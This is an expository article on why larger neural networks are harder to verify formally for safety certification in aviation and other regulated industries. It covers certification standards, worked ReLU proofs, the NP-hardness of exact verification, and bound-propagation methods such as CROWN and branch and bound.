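# Why larger machine-learning models are harder to verify formally for safety certification

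## What has to be proved before a learned model can be certified?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Chip makers and aircraft manufacturers have used it for years on hardware and conventional software. More recently, researchers have adapted it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a programmer's instructions. It matters most for certified systems such as aircraft and trains, which may enter service only after evidence shows, to a required standard, that they meet their safety requirements. Proofs about a neural network generally become harder as the network grows. This is the basis of an argument for giving safety-critical functions to smaller or simpler models, and the argument depends as much on how certification works as on the mathematics.

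### From a hazard to a piece of evidence

Certification begins with the whole machine, such as an aircraft. Engineers list the ways each of its functions could fail and classify each failure by its effect, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the accepted relation between the severity of a failure and how rare it must be for large aeroplanes in the United States. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, gives two requirements for a function as critical as flight control. No single failure may cause its loss, and the rate of loss must stay below one in a billion flight hours.

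Suppose a component estimates how much runway a landing aircraft needs to stop. The hazard is that the aircraft runs off the end. The system's safety requirement might be that the crew gets a warning whenever the runway is too short. The component's narrower requirement is then that its estimate must never fall below the true stopping distance. The severity of an overrun also sets the component's assurance level, which determines how rigorous its development must be. Aviation uses five levels, from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic). Once the requirements and level are set, engineers collect verification evidence from reviews, analyses, tests or proofs, and tie each item to a requirement.

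Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours before an aircraft enters service, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Standards therefore regulate how engineers build and check software, on the principle that stricter rules leave fewer faults. The standard for aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It describes objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that they have been met. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, though not the only one.

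This approach has a good safety record but is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, reported that no deaths had been attributed to wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous edition of the standard appeared in 1992, but that some projects spent seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Partly because of this expense, DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proof to replace some tests. Airbus had already replaced tests with proof for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers wrote a contract for each function, stating what its inputs would satisfy and what its outputs had to satisfy, and a theorem prover checked the code against the contract.

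DO-333 permits proof but does not require it. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* in 2010, while they were still helping to draft it. They expected testing of the final executable code to remain mandatory, whatever engineers had proved.

Other industries work similarly. Railway software follows EN 50128, which recommends artificial intelligence only at its lowest integrity level. Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for failures of electronics and software, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as a learned function misreading a scene.

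### What a network computes, and what a proof about it states

Most verification research concerns networks with ReLU neurons. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and passes every resulting number through the function max(0, z), called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to write out, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂:

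z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0.5), the first layer gives 1.5 and 0.5, the second layer gives 3 and 0, and the outputs are 3 and −6.

If f is the function that a network computes, a property has the form "for all x in X, f(x) is in Y." Let X be the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the property be that y₁ is never below y₂. This property is true because y₁ is the output of a ReLU, so it cannot be negative, and y₂ is minus a sum of ReLU outputs, so it cannot be positive. This short proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in X. A second property, that y₁ never exceeds 5, is false because the input (1, −1) gives y₁ = 6. One such counterexample is enough to refute a property.

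Programs called verifiers search for these proofs and counterexamples automatically. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The small network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. On the square, z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so y₁ cannot exceed 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound is correct but loose, because z₁ and z₂ cannot both reach 2 for the same input. The true maximum is 6. A verifier that relied on this calculation alone would be sound, but it could not prove that y₁ stays below 7.

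Certification requires soundness. Brown and colleagues report that under DO-333 an analysis counts as formal only if it never asserts a property that may be false. Completeness is a less strict requirement. A theorem of computability theory shows that no tool for verifying ordinary programs can be automatic, fully general, sound and complete. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) concludes from avionics practice that soundness and automation are the two qualities to keep. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and their running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

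A requirement has to be written as mathematics before anyone can prove that a model meets it. "Never below the true stopping distance" can be written this way once engineers supply a formula that safely overstates the distance for each speed, weight and runway condition. There is no such formula for "recognises every stop sign", so researchers who study image classifiers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the output stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. This property is precise but much weaker than the original requirement, because it covers only the chosen images and inputs close to them.

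### Why tests and code coverage give weak evidence

A test checks one input. In the small network, the inputs that push y₁ above 5 fill about 1.7% of the square, and fifty random tests would miss all of them about 42% of the time. That network takes only two numbers as input, while a camera image contains thousands or millions. Delseny and colleagues observe that any test campaign on problems of that kind covers an infinitesimal part of the input space. Requirements containing "always" or "never" are the hardest to verify by testing, because in general no finite set of tests can establish them.

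The structure of conventional software makes up for much of this. Each branch of a program treats a whole group of inputs in the same way, so a few tests per branch can stand in for many. DO-178C builds on that with structural coverage analysis, in which engineers measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Any code the tests did not run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

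Code coverage is mostly uninformative for a neural network, because the code is a loop that multiplies and adds, and nearly every input runs all of it. One image brings coverage close to 100%, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. A good network and a dangerous one differ in their weights, which are data and so aren't measured by code coverage.

Researchers have proposed substitutes, among them neuron coverage, which measures how many neurons the tests have activated. A stricter version requires each neuron to be on in at least one test and off in at least one other. In the small network, three tests, at (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), achieve this for all four neurons, but y₁ never rises above 3, so they miss the failures near (1, −1). Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give a general reason why such coverage can miss failures in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable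 Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*: a neuron lacks the clear meaning that a program variable has, so neuron coverage may be unrelated to the property under test.

A proof covers a requirement exhaustively but does not show whether another requirement is missing. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four tasks: justify every assumption behind the proof, show that the set of requirements is complete, check for unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, and look for code that serves no requirement. Completeness is particularly difficult to show for learned models, because developers often turn to learning when they cannot write down the whole function.

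### The argument for smaller models

The case can be stated as premises and a conclusion. In the first line, "operational design domain" means the set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate.

1. Certification needs evidence that the safety requirements hold over the whole operational design domain. (Regulatory)
2. Tests only sample that domain. (Mathematical)
3. A sound proof covers every input in the set that it names. (Mathematical)
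4. The cost of a proof, or the looseness of its bounds, grows with the model. (Mathematical for the worst case, empirical for the networks that people actually build)
5. So, other things equal, a smaller or more structured model is easier to certify.

Authorities require evidence in proportion to the assurance level, and proof is only one kind of evidence. According to Delseny and colleagues, if engineers could completely prove a component's top-level requirements, an authority might let them skip some intermediate development steps; if verification is weak, those steps need more effort. On this view, a model whose requirements can't be proved takes more work to certify, but certification may still be possible.

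The argument depends mostly on the premise about how much computation verification takes. Delseny and colleagues called poor scaling to deep networks one of the great problems of proof after training, and noted that published work mostly dealt with small networks. Two years later, Bensalem and colleagues wrote more strongly that large models "cannot be analysed analytically" because of their size and complexity. They said that existing methods for local robustness are limited by either the number of neurons or the number of input dimensions that may vary. A small network with a very large input can therefore still be hard to verify, so the difficulty does not depend on parameter count alone.

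Bensalem and colleagues also argue that because conventional software is already hard to verify at several thousand lines of code, verification is unlikely to work for networks with millions or billions of neurons. This is the least convincing part of their case. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a tool that checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as division by zero, with very few false alarms. Astrée works at that scale because its designers fitted it to one class of program and one class of property. Size did not prevent proof there, and the question for neural networks is whether they have any structure that a verifier could use in the same way.

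Bensalem and colleagues accept the premises but keep the large network and weaken the guarantee. They propose statistical bounds on the probability that the system fails on a random demand, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Their reason is that other things may not be equal. Large models can perform well, and a small model that is easy to verify is no use if it cannot do the job.

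### Proof by design and proof after training

Whether a model's size matters also depends on when the proof happens. Delseny and colleagues distinguish properties that designers build into a model from properties that engineers check after training.

Proof by design takes two steps. The designer shows that some constraint on the model implies the property, and then shows that the model obeys the constraint. Suppose the runway component's estimate must never fall as landing speed rises. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower an output, because each layer turns an increase in its inputs into either an increase or no change in its outputs. This completes the first step for networks of every size. The second step is to check that no weight is negative, which takes work proportional to the number of weights and is easy even for a network with a million of them.

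However, the constraint rules out many functions that the network could otherwise have learned. It also guarantees only this one property, so a network that obeys it may still underestimate the stopping distance. Delseny and colleagues mention other constraints of this kind, including limits on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit change of input. They also warn that a property that holds at 64-bit precision needs checking again if the aircraft's computer runs the model at 16 bits.

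In proof after training, the verifier has to take whatever network training produced and analyze how its weights interact. This gets harder as the network grows, so the premise that larger models are harder to verify applies mainly to this kind of proof.

The white paper's "backward analysis" applies this distinction to choosing models. Engineers start with models that have good properties for certification and work out which problems those models can solve, with what guarantees and within what limits, instead of following the usual practice of starting with a problem, training the model that performs best on it, and looking for evidence afterwards. The paper gives two examples. The first is the decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests on the input, so the path from root to leaf fully explains the answer and the tree itself can serve as a detailed specification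 for the programmers. The second is the ReLU network of moderate size, on which the Reluplex solver had proved properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, though only properties expressible as linear combinations of variables.

For some problems this search will fail. According to the white paper's survey of techniques, linear models have good mathematical properties but perform poorly on complex or high-dimensional tasks, combinations of trees are inefficient on images, and neural networks handle such data well but need many parameters. A model chosen for its provability might well suit a runway estimate computed from speed, weight and surface condition, but probably not the task of finding the runway in a camera image. Delseny and colleagues nevertheless wanted research to move from "performance first" to "property first", and complained that designers still had very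 few guidelines for building networks with such properties.

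## Why does exact verification take exponential time in the worst case?

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. If no neuron changed state across the input set, the network would be linear there, and a bound on its output would be easy to prove. But different inputs switch on different neurons, and each additional neuron can double the number of on/off combinations that an exact proof has to cover.

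### Proof by cases

Adding the first two neurons of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives a single output y. Both inputs again lie between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that y never exceeds 2. Bounding each neuron separately only proves that y is at most 4, because each neuron can reach 2.

An exact proof considers each on/off pattern in turn. Each pattern holds in one part of the square, defined by linear inequalities, and y is linear there. Maximising a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

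| z₁ | z₂ | Inputs with this pattern | y | Maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2, at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the square, so the property holds. If one of the maxima had been above 2, the linear program would have returned the input that reaches it, which is a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete.

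Exact verification by enumeration solves one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. A computer that solved a billion linear programs a second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to check them all.

Only unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the input set, add to this count. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are always on, y equals 2x₁, and verification needs only one linear program. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends partly on the input set.

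### Splitting cases only when necessary

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that avoids most of these cases in practice. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a set of linear equations and a current value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm repeatedly picks an out-of-range variable and moves it back into range, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. If no adjustment can bring a variable into range, the problem has no solution.

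Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the neuron's input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). When it finds a pair that violates this constraint, it changes one of the two variables to satisfy it and continues.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes one input x and outputs the sum of two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with all values at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The other neuron's input becomes −0.5, so its output should be 0, which it already is. Reluplex has found an answer without considering any on/off cases.

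Sometimes one repair keeps undoing another. Once Katz and colleagues' program has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem in two, trying the neuron first in one state and then in the other. To prove that a property holds, it must show that every resulting case is impossible, but this can take far fewer cases than there are patterns. In the two-neuron example, suppose the program is checking whether y can be greater than 2 and splits on z₁. If z₁ is off, y equals z₂, which cannot exceed 2, so this case is impossible whatever the state of z₂. If z₁ is on, a split on z₂ produces two more impossible cases. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. This reduction grows with the network. In a network of 300 neurons, ruling out a case after 50 splits eliminates 2²⁵⁰ patterns at once.

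Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which can make more neurons stable. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the rest. By contrast, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three of eight simple queries about these networks within about a second but timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases.

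Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness. The procedure still takes exponential time in the worst case, because on some networks it may have to split on nearly every neuron.

### Why a much faster algorithm is unlikely

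There is strong reason to believe that no exact verification algorithm can be fast on every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest questions in this class are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a property has a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired errors in the proof.

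The proof has to show that the question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the evidence, because running the network on it is enough to check it. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument didn't rule out a network whose only counterexamples have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. A single linear program then determines whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample. This also fixes the gap in the earlier argument, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one with a reasonably short description.

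The proof also has to show that the question is as hard as anything in NP. It does this by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D),

and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

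1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause's value is 0. If one or more terms are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause's value is 1. The network adds the clause values, so for the formula above its output reaches 3 only when every clause is true. Setting B and C to 1 and the other inputs to 0 gives an output of 3. The property "the output is always below 3" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

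This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and any formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these neurons exclude nothing between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange instead used ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected the error in a later version of their paper.

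Sälzer and Lange went on to show that one hidden layer is enough to make verification NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem in NP. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they use 2n + m ReLUs to compute

Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where the sum on the left runs over the variables and the sum on the right over the clauses. Each variable contributes at most ½, and only when it is 0 or 1, while each clause that fails subtracts from the total. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. Restricting the weights does not help much either. The problem stays NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

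NP-completeness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP. An exponential lower bound requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Because the one-layer network needs only a few neurons per variable and clause, the hypothesis implies that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons for some networks.

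Proving a property also differs from refuting it in how easily the result can be checked. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network. Showing that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange note, and if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some true properties have no short proof in any format. For some networks, even a verifier with unlimited time would then be unable to produce a proof that a certification authority could check quickly.

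### How inputs and depth affect the number of cases

The figure of 2ⁿ is an upper limit, and a network with few inputs may fall far short of it. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches between off and on along a straight line in the plane. The line for a new neuron crosses each existing line at most once, so the n-th line adds at most n regions. Fifty neurons therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. In general, one layer of n ReLUs on d inputs has at most

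C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

linear pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For two neurons on two inputs this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so all four patterns can occur, as they did in the worked example. Once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and the limit on inputs no longer helps.

Each added layer can multiply the number of pieces. Within each region that the first layer creates, every neuron in the second layer receives a linear function of the original inputs, so the second layer can divide that region again, and later layers can do the same. A network with five inputs and 300 neurons in one layer can have at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ pieces. If the same neurons are arranged in six layers of 50, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸.

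These are only upper limits, but depth can produce exponentially many pieces. For example, a layer of two neurons can compute 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into an identical layer gives two peaks and four linear pieces. Each further layer doubles both, so twenty layers give 2²⁰, or about a million, pieces. This network has one input and 40 neurons, which could produce only 41 pieces if they were all in a single layer.

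*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) turns this way of counting into an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. For L hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, its running time is n raised to the power L × d, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. If d and L are fixed and small, that is polynomial in n, so the algorithm is feasible for a wide, shallow network with two or three inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784, so the exponent is 784 × L.

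Froese and colleagues also proved that this simple method is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. In that case, when the number of layers is fixed, no algorithm can make the exponent grow substantially more slowly than the number of inputs. When the number of inputs is fixed instead, the same limit applies to the number of layers. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

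Verification can be hard even when a deep network is narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input and four neurons per layer. Their construction encodes a whole 3-SAT assignment as one number in base 4, with a digit 1 for each true variable and a 3 for each false one. Successive layers extract the digits and check the clauses, while other neurons penalise inputs that are not close to a valid code. With one neuron per layer, verification is easy because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and it has few linear pieces. The complexity for widths of two and three is still unknown when the input can be any number from 0 to 1.

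### Quantised and smooth networks

Engineers often run quantised networks on small processors. These networks replace real numbers with integers of limited length, and a bit-exact proof covers the rounding and overflow of that integer arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that bit-exact verification of these networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class of problems, PSPACE, includes NP and is probably larger.

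The result assumes that the property is a formula about bits and that the problem description gives each integer's length in binary, so a short description can specify very long integers. If the integers have a fixed length, such as 8 bits, a counterexample is short and easy to check, so the search for one stays within NP. For a network with only two 8-bit inputs, a computer can try all 65,536 input combinations.

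Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces, so networks that use them can't be verified by guessing a pattern and solving a linear program. Bournez and colleagues cite proofs that verification with some non-linear activations is hard for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) state more broadly that smooth activations make verification at least as hard as ReLUs do, but the result they cite is about training networks, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

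### What worst-case hardness implies about large networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of each size, so it does not imply that a particular large network is hard to verify. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles and would not be trained for a practical task. Solvers for 3-SAT and similar problems often perform well on practical instances despite the same worst case, and Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to behave similarly.

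Exact verification remains hard in the worst case even when weights vary slightly from exact values such as ½ or 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyses networks with a small random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, added to every weight and constant. The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The difference in network output between these two kinds of formula grows in proportion to the number of clauses, as does the total effect of the noise, and noise this small almost never changes the answer. No sound and complete verifier can therefore run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

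The hard cases are not fragile, but that does not make them typical. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons or a special structure. For example, the runway network has no negative weights, so its output is highest when every input is at the top of its range. A verifier can therefore prove an upper limit on the output by running the network once.

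Parameter count is also a poor measure of verification difficulty. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and one output has 39,301 parameters and up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, linear pieces. A network with 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and one output has 40,001 parameters and at most about 50 million pieces. The first network's limit is more than 20 million times higher, even though it has slightly fewer parameters and far fewer neurons.

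If P ≠ NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network, so a manufacturer cannot promise an authority, from a network's size alone, that an exact proof will finish in time. The manufacturer can safely make that promise if the number of unstable neurons is kept small, or if the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are both kept small. Keeping the network shallow, narrow or simple in its weights is not enough on its own. Size matters mainly because a larger network can have more unstable neurons, and usually more inputs and layers.

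Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. A fast verifier can still compute upper bounds that are always correct, but if P ≠ NP, for some networks those bounds will be far too high to be useful.

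## Why do faster, approximate proofs weaken as networks grow?

A verifier can avoid checking every on/off pattern by replacing the exact set of possible outputs with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. If every point in the relaxation satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce, and the proof is sound. If some point violates the property, that point may not be a real output, so the result is inconclusive. Relaxations take only polynomial time to compute, but they usually fit large networks less closely than small ones, so more true properties go unproved.

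### Ranges for each neuron

The simplest relaxation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. Interval bound propagation starts from the ranges of the inputs and works forward through the layers. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The lower bound pairs each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

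In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, this calculation gives the bound y ≤ 4, twice the true maximum. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, but a range doesn't show which inputs produce which values.

### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that keeps this information by bounding each neuron with linear functions. Take an unstable neuron whose input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

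ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Any line αs with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. A stable neuron is already linear, so it needs no relaxation.

In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is s/2 + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The remaining error arises because the lines only approximate the neurons' outputs. At the input (1, 0), for instance, each neuron outputs 1 but its upper line gives 1.5.

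In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each neuron with a negative weight. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. It is the function's value at the centre plus the sum of each input's half-width times the absolute value of its coefficient. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, given suitable lines that enclose them.

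Each upper line depends on l and u, so CROWN first has to bound every neuron's input. It does this by treating that input as the output and making another backward pass. For L layers of n neurons, this takes about L²/2 multiplications of n-by-n matrices. The work is still polynomial, but with ordinary matrix multiplication, doubling the depth quadruples it and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

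### Optimising the slopes

For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αx never goes above ReLU(x), but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the lower bound (α − ½)x, whose minimum over the same range is −|α − ½|. That is −½ for a slope of 0 or 1, but a slope of ½ gives the exact minimum of 0.

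In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjusted the slopes by gradient steps, as in training. This method is now called α-CROWN. Every setting it tries gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. If the ranges l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the upper line and both extreme lower lines, 0 and s. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that program because its slopes also tighten the ranges in earlier layers. Adjusting the slopes does not improve the bound of 3 in the two-neuron example, because that example uses only upper lines.

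### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a property undecided, a complete verifier can split an unstable neuron, as Reluplex does, and bound each case separately. Within a case, that neuron is linear and contributes no error. To prove that y never exceeds 2, the verifier could proceed as follows:

| Case | Linear upper bound on y | Its maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
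| z₁ on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | undecided, so split z₂ |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |
| z₁ on, z₂ on | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases, or leaves, are the same as in the Reluplex proof. This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks as long as it uses the restrictions that the splits create.

The example happens to work without those restrictions, but many proofs do not. Suppose the output is y + x₁ and both neurons are off. Then y is 0 and the output is x₁, which can reach 1 on the whole square. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most 0 in this case, so x₁ cannot be positive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, included such restrictions by giving each one a non-negative multiplier β. Here, with both multipliers at ½, the upper bound becomes

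x₁ − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

The bound is valid because each subtracted quantity is zero or negative. Gradient steps can find the multipliers together with the slopes.

The multipliers also handle contradictory splits, such as x₁ ≤ 0 for one neuron and x₁ ≥ ½ for another. No input satisfies both, but a verifier that ignored the restrictions could keep failing to prove this empty case. Xu and colleagues showed that this can make branch and bound incomplete, and used linear programs to detect such cases. With β multipliers, the upper bound on an empty case can fall without limit, which lets the verifier rule it out.

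Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

### How looseness builds up

If a layer's input ranges have half-widths given by a vector r, interval analysis computes the half-widths after multiplication by the weight matrix W as |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Taking absolute values discards every cancellation between positive and negative terms, so the ranges can widen with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the half-widths as growing by a factor of about ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, the size of its largest eigenvalue.

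A layer without ReLUs can turn (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2. This reflects the plane, so applying it twice restores the original point. After twenty such layers, the outputs equal the inputs, so if the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the outputs do too. But interval bounds widen by a factor of √2 at every layer and reach −1,024 to 1,024 after twenty. CROWN gets the exact range because its coefficients cancel.

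Interval bounds loosen faster in wider networks. A common way to initialise ReLU networks draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. This keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer, but the absolute values of the weights into one neuron add up to about 1.13√n. ReLU cuts off roughly half of each range, so interval widths grow by a factor of about 0.56√n per layer. That factor is about 9 for layers of 256 neurons and 18 for layers of 1,024. Training changes the weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to a trained network.

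Linear bounds loosen more slowly, but their errors also compound across layers. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). If the range is symmetric around zero, the gap is a quarter of the range's width. A wide range in one layer therefore causes a large error, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

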